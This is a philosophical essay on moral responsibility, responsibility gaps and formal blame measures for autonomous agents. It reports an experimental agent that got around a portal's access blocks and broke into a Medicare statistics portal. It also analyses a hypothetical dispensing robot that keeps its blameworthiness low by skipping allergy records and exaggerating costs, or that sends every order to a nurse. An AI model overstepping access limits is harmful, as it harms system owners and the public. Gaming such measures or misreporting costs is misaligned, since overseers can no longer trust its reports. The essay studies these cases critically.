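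Second-order responsibility is more natural in another of Jiang and Naumov's examples. The chair of a conference's review committee forgets to assign a submitted paper to anyone. No committee member is responsible for the missing review, but the chair is responsible for the fact that none of them is. This describes her failure well because assigning reviewers was her job. Factory A has no such job, and we can object much more simply that it poisoned the river.

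Jiang and Naumov try to avoid having several responsible agents, but Mohsen and Naumov want at least k agents to be responsible for any harm, as a protection against unreliable AI agents. In their example, six factories must each dump a load into one of two nearby lakes. There are three lakes in total, each within reach of four factories, and the fish in a lake die only if all four dump there. One AI agent directs the first three factories and another directs the last three. Either agent could have saved all the fish by sending one of its loads to each lake, so both are responsible if any fish die. Mohsen and Naumov prove that if the decisions can be reassigned so that at least k agents are responsible for any harm, this can be done with only k agents.

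A second responsible agent is a safeguard only if the first doesn't use it as an excuse to do less. Jiang and Naumov worry about diffusion of responsibility because people often do less when they know others could step in. But people who think another person's responsibility reduces their own are mistaken, as the two men with the car would be if they thought so.

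## Who must answer when no one is blameworthy?

A seven-year-old kicks a ball through a neighbour's window while her father is watching her as closely as anyone could expect. She is too young to deserve much blame, and he did nothing wrong. The neighbour can still expect him to come round, explain what happened and pay for the glass. Although he is not blameworthy, he has a duty to answer, which is an obligation to explain, repair or prevent a harm.

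His duty comes from his role as a parent, and a ship's captain has a similar duty. If an experienced officer runs the ship aground while the captain is asleep, the shipping company will want a report from the captain as well as the officer. The captain may be able to show in her report that she chose a competent officer, left clear orders and needed the sleep, and so is not to blame for the grounding. She would still be doing wrong if she refused to write the report.

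People can have a duty to pay for harm even when they aren't to blame for it. Under the common law, people who keep dangerous wild animals are usually liable for the harm the animals do, however strong the cage was. Employers are liable for many of the wrongs their employees commit at work, even if they chose and supervised those employees well. Someone has to bear the loss, and when a tiger bites someone, it seems fairer to put the loss on the owner than on the victim, because the owner chose to keep the tiger. This reason doesn't imply that the owner was at fault.

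An insurer can pay on the owner's behalf, but it can't take over every duty to answer. If the neighbour got a cheque from an insurance company and never heard from the father, she would reasonably feel that something was missing.

Knowing who could have prevented a harm isn't enough to tell us who must answer for it. Jiang and Naumov describe how Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit his car from behind, breaking his neck. In their model, the uncle could have guaranteed that there was no collision by driving on, while the lorry driver could do nothing once the car in front had braked, so on the strategy definition the uncle is responsible for the collision and the lorry driver isn't. Yet most of us would expect the lorry driver to explain what happened, because drivers have a duty to keep a safe distance.

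### The driver who did nothing wrong

Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who killed a child even though he kept a safe distance and broke no other rule. Williams thought it right for other people to comfort the driver by telling him that it wasn't his fault, but added that we would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too readily. The driver's feeling, which Williams called agent-regret, can also lead him to do things a bystander wouldn't think of doing, such as trying to make some kind of amends to the parents even if his insurer has already paid them.

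The driver can rightly feel worse than the bystander without believing that he was at fault. Agent-regret only requires the thought that he killed a child, which is true of him and not of the bystander. One could object that agent-regret is a mistake because, although the driver's concern for the child is to his credit, he is treating an accident as if it were a crime. This would be a good objection if he felt guilty, since guilt includes the thought that he did wrong, but agent-regret does not include that thought.

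If the parents want to meet the driver, he should also be willing to tell them what happened, although this will be painful. But they can't sensibly ask him why he killed their child, because he didn't choose to and so had no reason. Anna had a reason for choosing to divert the trolley, so the dead man's family could ask her for it. The driver has a duty to answer for the child's death, but he isn't morally responsible for it.

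### Forward-looking responsibility

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel distinguishes backward-looking responsibility, for what has already happened, from forward-looking responsibility, for what should happen. One forward-looking kind is an obligation to see to it that something is the case. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) distinguish this from having a task in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*. A worker whose task is to tighten the bolts on a bridge has to tighten them herself. A manager responsible for the bridge's safety can delegate all the work, but she has to make sure somebody does it.

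People can acquire such an obligation by promising or by taking the initiative. They can also have it just because things go best if they do, as when the only doctor on a plane has to look after a sick passenger.

While the bridge is standing, the manager's forward-looking responsibility is a duty, not moral responsibility for something that has happened. But van de Poel points out that the two are connected. If the bridge falls, we will ask the manager to account for it because its safety was her responsibility.

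### Taking responsibility

David Enoch gives a different account of the lorry driver in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2012). He agrees that the driver isn't responsible for the death when it happens. But he thinks morality may require the driver to take responsibility for it, and that the driver becomes responsible by doing so, much as we acquire an obligation by making a promise.

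Enoch thinks we can take responsibility only for things within what he calls the penumbra of our agency, which includes the unlucky results of our own actions and perhaps what our children or our country do. A passer-by, for example, couldn't take responsibility for the accident, and the parents would be confused if she said she was doing so.

Enoch's account explains why a driver who shrugs and walks away seems to be doing something wrong even though the accident wasn't his fault. But it also seems to imply that this driver never becomes responsible, because he never takes responsibility. Enoch can reply that we may criticise him for not taking it. But the parents' claim to an explanation doesn't seem to depend on whether he does. It is simpler to say that he has a duty to answer from the start, and that taking responsibility is how a decent person acknowledges that duty.

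Taking responsibility for a harm doesn't make someone morally responsible for it. The passer-by who broke the car window can give her reasons for breaking it. The father can't give reasons for his daughter's kick, however sincerely he takes responsibility for it, because it wasn't his act. He can explain how he was looking after her, apologise and pay. Taking responsibility gives him duties that matter to the neighbour, and these duties are also called "responsibility".

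However, a person can be morally responsible for how they carry out these duties. Suppose the lorry driver panics and drives off without calling an ambulance. He is then to blame for leaving, though still not for hitting the child.

### Do learning machines create a responsibility gap?

In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* that machines that learn would cause harms for which nobody is responsible. His argument has roughly four steps:

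1. We can fairly hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does only if they can control it and predict its behaviour well enough.
2. A machine that learns can change how it behaves after it leaves the factory.
3. Its maker and operator may therefore be unable to predict or control what it does.
4. So when it causes harm, we can't fairly hold them responsible.

Suppose a lift learns from experience how to serve the people in a building, and one day it leaves someone stranded on the top floor. No engineer wrote the rule it was following, and perhaps nobody could have found that rule by inspecting the system. The lift can't be responsible, so nobody is. Matthias thought we would have to either give up such machines or accept this gap in responsibility, and he didn't expect us to give them up.

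The weak point is how much a maker has to predict to be blameworthy. When John started the treadmill, foreseeing that someone would get hurt was enough to make him blameworthy, even if he didn't foresee a broken arm. Similarly, a company may not know which of its machines will do harm, or how, but still know that some will. Suppose a software agent has a one in 100 million chance of breaking into someone else's computer during a test. If the company runs a billion tests, it should expect about ten break-ins, so it can't excuse them all by saying that each one was a surprise.

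This reply works only if the company took an unreasonable risk. Suppose instead that a self-driving car is much safer than human drivers, its makers tested it thoroughly, and it still kills someone. Perhaps nobody is to blame. In *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023), Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp accept this but deny that it leaves a responsibility gap. They argue that some of the harms machines cause are blameless, like many other accidents, and that people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest.

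Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think we should worry about control gaps instead. A machine has a control gap if its control over its behaviour falls short of the guidance control it should imitate, so that it is riskier than is morally acceptable. The delivery robot that turns left at every junction has a control gap even if it never meets a cyclist. A practical advantage of their proposal is that engineers can look for control gaps before anyone gets hurt.

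A harm for which nobody deserves blame isn't in itself a puzzle. But when a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it, people naturally look for a culprit. In 2016, John Danaher described a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for what a robot did but can't find anyone who deserves it. We shouldn't close this gap by punishing someone who doesn't deserve it.

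Some philosophers would close the responsibility gap by having someone volunteer to be responsible. According to Lima and colleagues, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens argue that people who supervise autonomous systems should take responsibility for deploying them, especially in war. A commander who agrees to this in advance can acquire a duty to explain what the weapons do and to compensate the victims, but agreeing doesn't make her blameworthy for the harm.

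### One gap or four?

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the debate has treated several different problems as one. The table applies their distinctions to a program that advises judges whether to release defendants on bail.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a harm | The court needlessly jails a defendant, although the judge and the developers were careful |
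| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | The judge can't tell the defendant why the program considered him dangerous |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | The court can't show citizens how it decides who gets bail |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and act on it | The developers don't think that checking for unfair errors is part of their job |

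Closing one gap can leave the others open. If the state compensated everyone it jailed needlessly, defendants would still not know why the program classified them as dangerous. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore want designers to consider the machine together with the people and institutions around it. Their aim is "meaningful human control", which requires the whole system to respond to the relevant human reasons and at least one person to understand it well enough to answer for what it does.

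Only the first gap is about blameworthiness. So even if Hindriks and Veluwenkamp are right that there is no problem about blame, the judge would still have nothing to tell the defendant.

### How do people judge a machine that advises on bail?

Lima and colleagues tested whether the public also separates these kinds of responsibility. They took real cases from Broward County, Florida, where courts used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. In the first experiment, 200 people assessed advisers, and in the second, 194 assessed decision-makers. Each person read eight cases, four with a human judge in that role and four with an AI program. They then rated statements about eight notions of responsibility from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

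| Notion | What the statement meant | Human compared with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | It should make sure that something happens | Higher for humans |
| Task | Doing this is its job | Higher for humans |
| Authority | It is in charge | Higher for humans |
| Power | It has the necessary skills | Higher for humans |
| Answerability | It should justify its advice or decision | Slightly higher for human advisers (by 0.167), no significant difference for decision-makers |
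| Cause | Its advice or decision led to the result | No significant difference |
| Blame or praise | It deserves blame or praise for the result | No significant difference in blame; more praise for human decision-makers (by 0.461) but not advisers |
| Liability | It should compensate the people harmed | No significant difference |

The differences in the first four rows were all more than 0.2 points. People's ratings for these four notions tended to rise and fall together, as did their ratings for cause, blame, praise and liability. Answerability belonged to neither group and got the highest ratings, for both humans and programs. So these participants wanted a justification from the human or program that advised or decided, largely independently of their willingness to blame.

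The result for blame is less striking than it sounds. Average ratings for cause and praise were close to 0, and those for blame and liability were even lower, so people mostly didn't want to blame the human or the program. They also had no opportunity to blame the developers or the court. The liability ratings are particularly hard to interpret because a program has no money to compensate anyone.

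*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies in which over 1,100 participants judged how much to blame a system, its designers and its users. When participants considered the system's decision unfair or harmful, they blamed its designers and users more, but their blame of the system changed little or not at all. How much they blamed the system depended mainly on whether they thought blaming a machine was a suitable response. Whether the system could explain its decisions didn't affect how much they blamed any of the three. If that result is reliable, people who ask for explanations have reasons other than finding someone to blame.

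### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was training and testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), the company had given the model a research task about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and accessed internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen any patient's records.

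We can't settle who is responsible for "the incident" as a whole, because it includes a break-in, a failure to prevent it and a slow response.

The software agent carried out the break-in. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, said blocks on the portal were telling the agent "no" and it found a way around them. On the formal definitions of intention, the break-in may even count as an intended means of getting the figures. But we should exempt current models from blame, and OpenAI says it didn't intend the break-in. If nobody at OpenAI was careless either, no one is blameworthy for the harm.

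Even when no one is blameworthy, someone has to answer for what happened. Jiang and Naumov suggest that responsibility for what artificial agents do should, for now, probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) similarly gives ultimate responsibility to the agent's owner, but his reasoning is different. His "Downstream Principle" holds that each independent part of a system is responsible for what it accepts from the others. A language model doesn't have to respond to a prompt, and the agent built around the model doesn't have to act on the response.

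That conclusion is sensible, but the principle would also make Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, responsible for letting the agent in, because the portal's server accepted the agent's commands. That is odd, because although Services Australia needed better security, a householder with a weak lock doesn't owe anyone an explanation for a burglary.

OpenAI couldn't have known that this agent would attack this portal, but whether it was careless depends on whether it should have foreseen that some of its agents might get past access controls if it gave them hard research questions, internet access and reduced safeguards. By OpenAI's own account, its later review covered "billions" of training and evaluation runs, so even a tiny risk per run would have mattered. Its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face doesn't count as a warning, because it happened in July. OpenAI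 is now checking its agents' tests back to November 2025. If it finds earlier break-ins that its staff had noticed, the charge of carelessness will be much stronger.

Ignorance will be a weaker excuse next time. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they didn't know the computer was loaded.

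The late disclosure is a much simpler case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from documents that a minister tabled in parliament:

| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public |
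| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |

For at least 29 days, people at OpenAI knew about the break-in and didn't tell Services Australia. They could have sent an email with almost no effort, so there is no responsibility gap here, and the novelty of the technology makes little difference. Like the driver who leaves the scene of an accident, OpenAI can be to blame for what it did afterwards even if it wasn't to blame for the break-in.

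Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. That could justify waiting a few days, but it is a poor reason for waiting a month, since anyone else who found the vulnerability could have used it in the meantime. Kwon also agreed that the break-in might not have come to light without the email, so Services Australia depended on OpenAI to tell it.

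The extra time didn't make the email accurate either. It said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the company later said that the model had retrieved some. Whoever has a duty to explain what happened also has a duty to correct the explanation if it turns out to be wrong.

Kwon told the inquiry, "Our response here was not good enough," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon was admitting a fault. OpenAI had apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) both for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response. The apology for the access doesn't have to be an admission of fault, any more than the father's apology for the window does.

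The duty to repair doesn't depend on fault either. OpenAI would have had to help put things right even if it had taken every reasonable precaution, because it ran the agent for its own purposes and had the records of what the agent did. It has promised technical support for the affected agencies and a task force with independent experts. It has also told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. Australian officials called the impact of the Medicare break-in relatively minor, so in this case explanation and prevention matter more than compensation.

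The law required less than morality did. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both acknowledged that they could choose whether to report such breaches. In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review and said it would make reporting mandatory. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) says that the review only asks officials to consider reporting requirements and doesn't create a new duty. The Australian Federal Police hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so it is unclear whether OpenAI broke any existing law.

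Officials will also consider a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. Courts could then convict a company without proof that anyone intended a break-in. The offence would be fair if it applied only to companies that neglected reasonable precautions. A company that took reasonable precautions should still have to explain and repair the damage, but it wouldn't deserve punishment.

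## Can the components be joined in one formal theory for autonomous agents?

The Medicare break-in raised separate questions about who caused it, who should have foreseen it and who had to explain it. An inquiry can consider these questions one at a time, but engineers who want a robot to take responsibility into account would prefer a single theory that the robot can calculate with.

Suppose a hospital robot can either dispense a drug at once or ask a nurse to check the order first. It estimates that the drug has a 0.10 chance of harming this patient, and that a check would cut the chance to 0.02. Asking costs 10 more than dispensing at once, and N is 100. The robot dispenses the drug at once, and the patient has a severe allergic reaction. The robot's degree of blameworthiness for the reaction is (0.10 − 0.02) × (100 − 10) / 100 = 0.072.

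The hospital also had a record of the patient's allergies, which the robot didn't read. Anyone who had read it would have put the chance of harm at 0.30. If we use this figure and assume that a check would still have cut the chance to 0.02, the degree is (0.30 − 0.02) × 0.9 = 0.252, three and a half times as high.

The right figure depends on why the robot didn't read the record. If it could have opened the record but skipped it to save time, it is like the doctor who ignored the warnings about a drug, and 0.252 is appropriate. If the hospital never gave it access, we should use 0.072 for the robot and look separately at the decision to install it without access.

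It is also unclear whose costs the 10 should include. Bob would have had to give up his own life to save Tom, but here the robot gives up nothing, and the nurse and the patients who have to wait bear the cost. If we leave out costs to others, the two degrees rise to 0.08 and 0.28.

### What no formula supplies

Suppose the robot assigns a utility of −100 to a reaction and −10 to asking first. By its own estimate, the expected utility is −10 if it dispenses at once and −2 − 10 = −12 if it asks first, so it dispenses. If the reaction were going to happen either way, the figures would be −100 and −110. The robot would still dispense at once, so it didn't intend the reaction.

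If the robot had put the risk above 0.12, these utilities would have led it to ask the nurse. It therefore responds to the risks it knows about but not to allergies, which is a gap in its control even if its program ran correctly.

Now suppose a human pharmacist makes the same choice after skipping the same record. The numbers stay the same, but we would blame the pharmacist for carelessness and exempt the robot. We could multiply the degree by a variable for capacity, set to 1 for the pharmacist and 0 for the robot. This would give the right answer, but only because we had already decided who has the capacity. Keshet holds that moral responsibility requires reasons, commitments and the ability to attribute one's acts to oneself, and nobody has shown how to calculate these from a causal model.

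Multiplying by 0 would also hide that someone still has to answer for the reaction. The hospital should tell the patient what happened, pay for any treatment and give the robot access to the records. These duties come from the hospital's role and its decision to use the robot, neither of which affects the robot's degree of blameworthiness.

| Component | Existing formal object | Result for the robot | What is missing |
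|---|---|---|---|
| Causation | Halpern and Pearl's definition, NESS, CNESS | Giving the drug caused the reaction | A rule for choosing the variables |
| Knowledge | Epistemic state | A risk of 0.10, or 0.30 with the record | A rule for whose probabilities to use |
| Degree of blameworthiness | δ, reduced by extra cost | 0.072 or 0.252 | A value for N, and a rule for whose costs count |
| Intention | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, Cano Córdoba's intention quotient | It didn't intend the reaction | The agent's real utilities, and a rule for which alternatives to compare |
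| Control | A list of available actions or strategies | It could have asked the nurse | A test of whether it responds to the right reasons |
| Capacity | None | Exempt | The whole test |
| Shared responsibility | Friedenberg and Halpern's group degree and its division | Depends on what the hospital and the manufacturer could have done | A rule for whose beliefs and costs to use |
| Duty to answer | None | Falls on the hospital | The duties of each role, and what the patient is owed |

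*AUDITA* (2026) describes a method for investigating harm caused by groups of software agents, using a causal model that represents some of their duties. The model's variables stand for the messages the agents sent and the messages they had a duty to send but didn't, such as an order to halt. This avoids blaming the King for a dead plant, because nobody required him to water it. If the hospital's rules required a check, the robot's failure to ask for one would have its own variable. But someone has to write the rules first, and the method covers only duties to prevent harm, not duties to explain or repair it.

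*AUDITA* also tests its causal claims by rerunning the agents with a message changed. An investigator could do this with the robot's software, but not with the nurse. If we assume that checks never cause harm themselves, the robot's figures imply that a fifth of the reactions would have happened even with a check, and we may never know whether this was one of them.

### A list of conditions

Braham and van Hees and Beckers all combine the components by listing conditions an agent must meet to be responsible. If the nurse would have noticed the allergy, the robot meets all the conditions in Beckers's Definition 10. Its program ran correctly, skipping the check caused the reaction, and the robot believed that asking first would have made a reaction less likely. It is therefore responsible for the reaction, as is the pharmacist.

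A list is useful for yes-or-no questions, such as whom to investigate, but it doesn't capture differences of degree. Even if a check would have cut the risk only from 0.10 to 0.0999, the robot would still meet the condition about its beliefs.

The conditions are also not fully independent. In Beckers's general scheme, the agent must have believed that another action would have avoided responsibility, so the definition of responsibility refers to itself. Beckers points out this circularity and removes it by using probabilities instead, including the probability of causing the outcome. Changing the definition of causation therefore changes both what the agent must have believed and what it must have done. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, by contrast, we can replace the definition of causation without changing the other components.

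Because an agent has to meet every condition, a mistake in one condition can reverse the verdict. In Frankfurt's story, Black plans to make Jones kill Smith but never has to intervene. Braham and van Hees represent people by their strategies, and Beckers shows that Black's strategy then counts as a cause of the death. Black could therefore be responsible for a killing he only planned. Braham and van Hees admit that their definition of causation can't handle strategies like Black's. They think this doesn't matter because the example is about Jones, but it does matter for judging whether Black is responsible.

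### A single number

Beckers's Definition 11 turns the list into a degree of responsibility. An agent who isn't responsible under Definition 10 has a degree of 0. For an agent who is, we calculate the degree as follows:

1. Find the actions that make the outcome least likely.
2. From these, choose the one that is least likely to cause the outcome.
3. Calculate how much more likely the outcome was with the agent's action than with the chosen one.
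4. Calculate how much more likely the agent was to cause the outcome with their action than with the chosen one. If the result is negative, use 0.
5. Multiply the result of step 4 by α (alpha) and add it to the result of step 3.

The number α sets how much it matters that the agent personally caused the outcome, as opposed to making it more likely.

Beckers gives the example of two assassins who shoot and kill the same victim. Suppose the first shoots 90% of the time, the second shoots only 10% of the time because he usually has second thoughts, and each knows the other's habits. If one bullet is enough to kill, the first assassin raises the chance of death from 0.1 to 1 by shooting, and the chance that he causes it from 0 to 1. His degree is therefore 0.9 + α. The table also covers a version in which the victim dies only if both bullets hit.

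| Agent | One bullet is enough | Both bullets are needed |
|---|---|---|
| First assassin, who usually shoots | 0.9 + α | 0.1 + 0.1α |
| Second assassin, who rarely shoots | 0.1 + α | 0.9 + 0.9α |

If one bullet is enough to kill the victim, the first of the two assassins is more responsible, because he expected the victim to live if he did not shoot. The second is more responsible if both bullets are needed, because he could count on the first to shoot.

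Beckers compares this pattern with experiments by Lara Kirfel and David Lagnado (2021). Participants judged which of two people was more responsible for an outcome, and they chose the person whose act was typical when either act was enough for the outcome, but the person whose act was atypical when both acts were needed. Kirfel and Lagnado could explain the second result more easily than the first, while Definition 11 predicts both.

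But we can't learn anything about α from these results, because both predictions hold whether α is 0 or 100. To estimate α, we would need people's judgments about someone like the soldier in the firing squad who is certain that the others will shoot. He makes no difference to the prisoner's chance of dying, but if all the bullets strike together, shooting makes him certain to cause the death, so his degree of responsibility is α. If α is 0, he is responsible to degree 0, which defeats the purpose of counting him as responsible.

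If α is larger, the degree can go above 1, which is a less serious problem. For example, with α = 0.5, the first assassin's degree is 1.4 when one bullet is enough. We can correct this by dividing every degree by 1 + α.

The number doesn't show the reason for the judgment. The assassin who turned on the bomb's second switch raised the chance of an explosion from 0.6 to 1 but made himself less likely to cause it, so his degree is 0.4. If α is 0.4, the soldier has the same degree. Yet the reasons differ, because the assassin could have made the explosion less likely, whereas the soldier could have refused to be one of the killers. Definition 11 also leaves out intention and cost, and adding them would make the number even harder to interpret.

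### A profile

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave causality, degree of blameworthiness and intention uncombined, which gives each agent a profile with a separate entry for each component.

A profile usefully separates what the agent believed before acting from what happened afterwards. Intention involves both, because an agent can aim at an outcome before acting, but we can call an act intentional only once the agent has performed it.

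We lose the ability to compare every pair of agents. We can call one agent's profile worse than another's if it is worse on one component and no better on the others. But the slower assassin intended to kill someone and didn't, while a drunk driver may kill someone without intending to, so we can't tell from their profiles which of them is worse.

We may not always need an answer. Burgess doubts that we can derive responsibility in systems with many AI agents from a single set of axioms, and expects verdicts to depend on independent parties who each judge by their own criteria. A profile suits this situation because the hospital, the manufacturer and the patient could agree on what the robot believed and caused even if they disagreed about how much each entry matters.

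*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tries to combine a profile with a single number. It rates each party's responsibility for a harm on several dimensions, such as law, morality and professional standards, and calculates a weighted average. Unlike the components in the table above, these dimensions concern the standards by which we judge a party, not what the party did or knew.

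The average has to satisfy several conditions. A party's responsibility must be proportional to how much it raised the probability of the harm, but it is 0 if the party couldn't reasonably have foreseen the harm. The parties' responsibility must add up to 1 in total. Institutions such as regulators take whatever is left over if they could have closed the gap and failed to.

These conditions don't determine the shares. Suppose the manufacturer raised the probability of the reaction by 0.3 and the hospital raised it by 0.1, and both could have foreseen it. Their shares could be 0.3 and 0.1, with 0.6 left for regulators, or 0.75 and 0.25, with nothing left. Both divisions total 1 and give the manufacturer three times the hospital's share, so we would need a further rule to choose between them.

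The measure of causation also fails for the two bullets that strike together, because neither assassin raised the probability of the death, so neither gets a share. *AUDITA* avoids this by using Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which gives each assassin 1/2, and doesn't require the degrees to add up to 1.

### How do people combine them?

Psychologists have studied how people weigh the components. In *A Theory of Blame* (2014), Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe argue that people ask a series of questions, and that each answer affects what they ask next. They first ask whether someone caused a bad event, and then whether the person did so intentionally. If so, they consider the person's reasons. If not, they ask whether the person should have prevented the event and whether they could have.

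If this is right, a weighted sum is the wrong formula, because each component's weight stays the same in every case. A duty to prevent harm hardly matters when we judge a poisoner, but it is central when we judge a pharmacist who didn't read a record. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) draws on the same research to test how language models judge responsibility. It also treats a duty to prevent the outcome as a key consideration when the outcome was unintentional.

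The weights also depend on what we ask people to judge. In *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*, Antonia Langenhoff and colleagues (2021) asked participants about committees that voted on a policy. Some participants rated how surprising a member's vote was and how important it was for the result. These ratings accurately predicted how responsible other participants considered the members. Importance mattered more when people judged responsibility, and surprise mattered more when they judged how wrong the vote was. Cushman's results about wrongness and punishment fit this pattern.

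So no single value of α would match all our judgments. We also shouldn't build some features of those judgments, such as blame blocking, into a robot.

The evidence favours recording the components as a profile and applying different rules to it for different purposes. A hospital deciding whether to retrain a pharmacist should give most weight to what the pharmacist knew and could have checked. To decide whom to compensate, it should start with who was harmed and what caused the harm.

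### Using the theory to choose

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect autonomous agents to use mainly the components that don't depend on what happens after the act, especially the degree of blameworthiness. The obvious rule would be to choose the action with the lowest degree. The dispensing robot would then ask the nurse, since its blameworthiness for a reaction is 0 if it asks and 0.072 if it doesn't.

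But it would also ask about every vitamin pill. Since extra cost never reduces a degree to 0, the safest action always has the lowest degree, even if it is only slightly safer and very expensive.

We could count the delays as another bad outcome. Suppose asking raises the chance that another patient waits too long for a painkiller from 0.01 to 0.05. The robot's degree for the delay is then 0.04 if it asks and 0 if it doesn't. To compare 0.04 for a delay with 0.072 for a reaction, the robot has to know how bad each outcome is, which the degree doesn't measure. Once it has utilities for both, it can simply maximise expected utility.

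Why, then, should the robot calculate its responsibility at all? If its utilities properly account for everyone affected, the degree of blameworthiness adds little to the decision. Better information would have helped much more in this case. With the record's figure of 0.30, the expected utility of dispensing at once is −30 and that of asking first is still −12, so the robot would have asked.

Responsibility can still matter when it makes a moral difference who does something. A soldier might refuse to join a firing squad even if refusing wouldn't improve the prisoner's chances, and we would want an armed robot to be able to refuse too. A measure of responsibility also lets people check a robot's decision when they don't trust its utilities.

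### Learning and computing

The robot would also need a source for its probabilities and utilities. Hammond and Belle's software learns them from recorded decisions. One of their tests used 100,000 simulated lung cancer cases. For patients whose cancer hadn't spread to the middle of the chest, doctors who relied on a CT scan alone had a small degree of blameworthiness (0.013) for the wrong treatment, compared with 0 for those who used a more reliable but riskier test.

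Software that learns from people also learns whom they favour. In Hammond and Belle's trolley survey, about a hundred people are on the main track, and the five or so on the side track may be strangers or the agent's family. When the probability that they were family rose from 0.3 to 0.6, the degree of blameworthiness for letting the hundred die fell from 0.153 to 0.110, because the agent had more to lose by diverting the trolley. This makes sense for a person. A robot has no family, but one that learned from nurses could still take fewer risks with a colleague's mother than with a stranger.

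The calculation can take a long time, because the number of combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no variable. Hammond and Belle's trolley model had 23 variables, which allow over 8 million combinations. They told the software which combinations were impossible, such as the same people being on both tracks, and this left 180.

Calculating whether something is an actual cause is generally much harder. On Halpern and Pearl's definition, we may have to search through a huge number of combinations of facts to change and facts to hold fixed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so computer scientists don't expect to find a fast general method for solving it. They think the same is true of calculating intention, but that it should be manageable in practice because few outcomes matter to any one agent.

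To use Definition 11 when deciding what to do, an agent needs to know how likely each action is to cause the outcome, so it would have to work out what causes the outcome in every situation it considers possible. A robot with a patient waiting may not have time for this.

### Avoiding responsibility instead of harm

Beckers suggests that a natural way to use a definition of responsibility is to require an AI system to try to avoid becoming responsible for harmful outcomes. This is different from requiring it to avoid harm. Definition 10 offers some protection, because an agent can't escape responsibility by choosing an action that it believes makes the harm more likely but makes the agent less likely to be the cause. But the definition depends on the agent's beliefs and options, which the agent may be able to change.

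The dispensing robot could keep its degree of blameworthiness at 0.072 instead of 0.252 by never opening the allergy records. If it also exaggerated the cost of a check, reporting 60 instead of 10, its degree would be 0.08 × 0.4 = 0.032, and the patient would be no safer.

A machine's owner can exploit a measure of responsibility too. In another of Mu and Najib's examples, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. If both had braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. Braking would therefore have cut the probability of a crash from 1 to 0.12. Mu and Najib divide that reduction of 0.88 between the cars, giving 0.64 to the first and 0.24 to the second. The second car gets less because it was less able to stop.

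If the second car's brakes don't work at all, the same method raises the first car's responsibility to 0.8 and lowers the second's to 0. That may be fair at the junction, since the second car could do nothing there. But if its owner pays a penalty in proportion to the car's responsibility, the owner has an incentive to leave the brakes broken. To remove this incentive, we would have to model the earlier decision not to repair them. Mu and Najib don't claim to have formalised moral responsibility, and this example shows why their measure shouldn't be used as if they had.

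Ashton warns that a program might misjudge how likely a result is so that it doesn't count as intending that result. He thinks this would be easier to detect in a program than in a person, because we can inspect the program's estimates. But some systems learn what to do without explicitly predicting the results, so they may have no such estimates.

Hu and colleagues judge each party by what a reasonably informed actor in its role would have foreseen, so that nobody gains from staying ignorant. Judging the robot this way means using 0.30 if it was supposed to read the record. The robot can't use that figure itself until it has read the record, but the hospital can require it to read every record before dispensing anything.

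The hospital should also set the costs of a check rather than accept the robot's figures. The robot should aim to keep patients safe at a reasonable cost, and people should judge its responsibility afterwards. A drug-dispensing robot that aimed to stay blameless might learn to send every difficult order to an overworked nurse.
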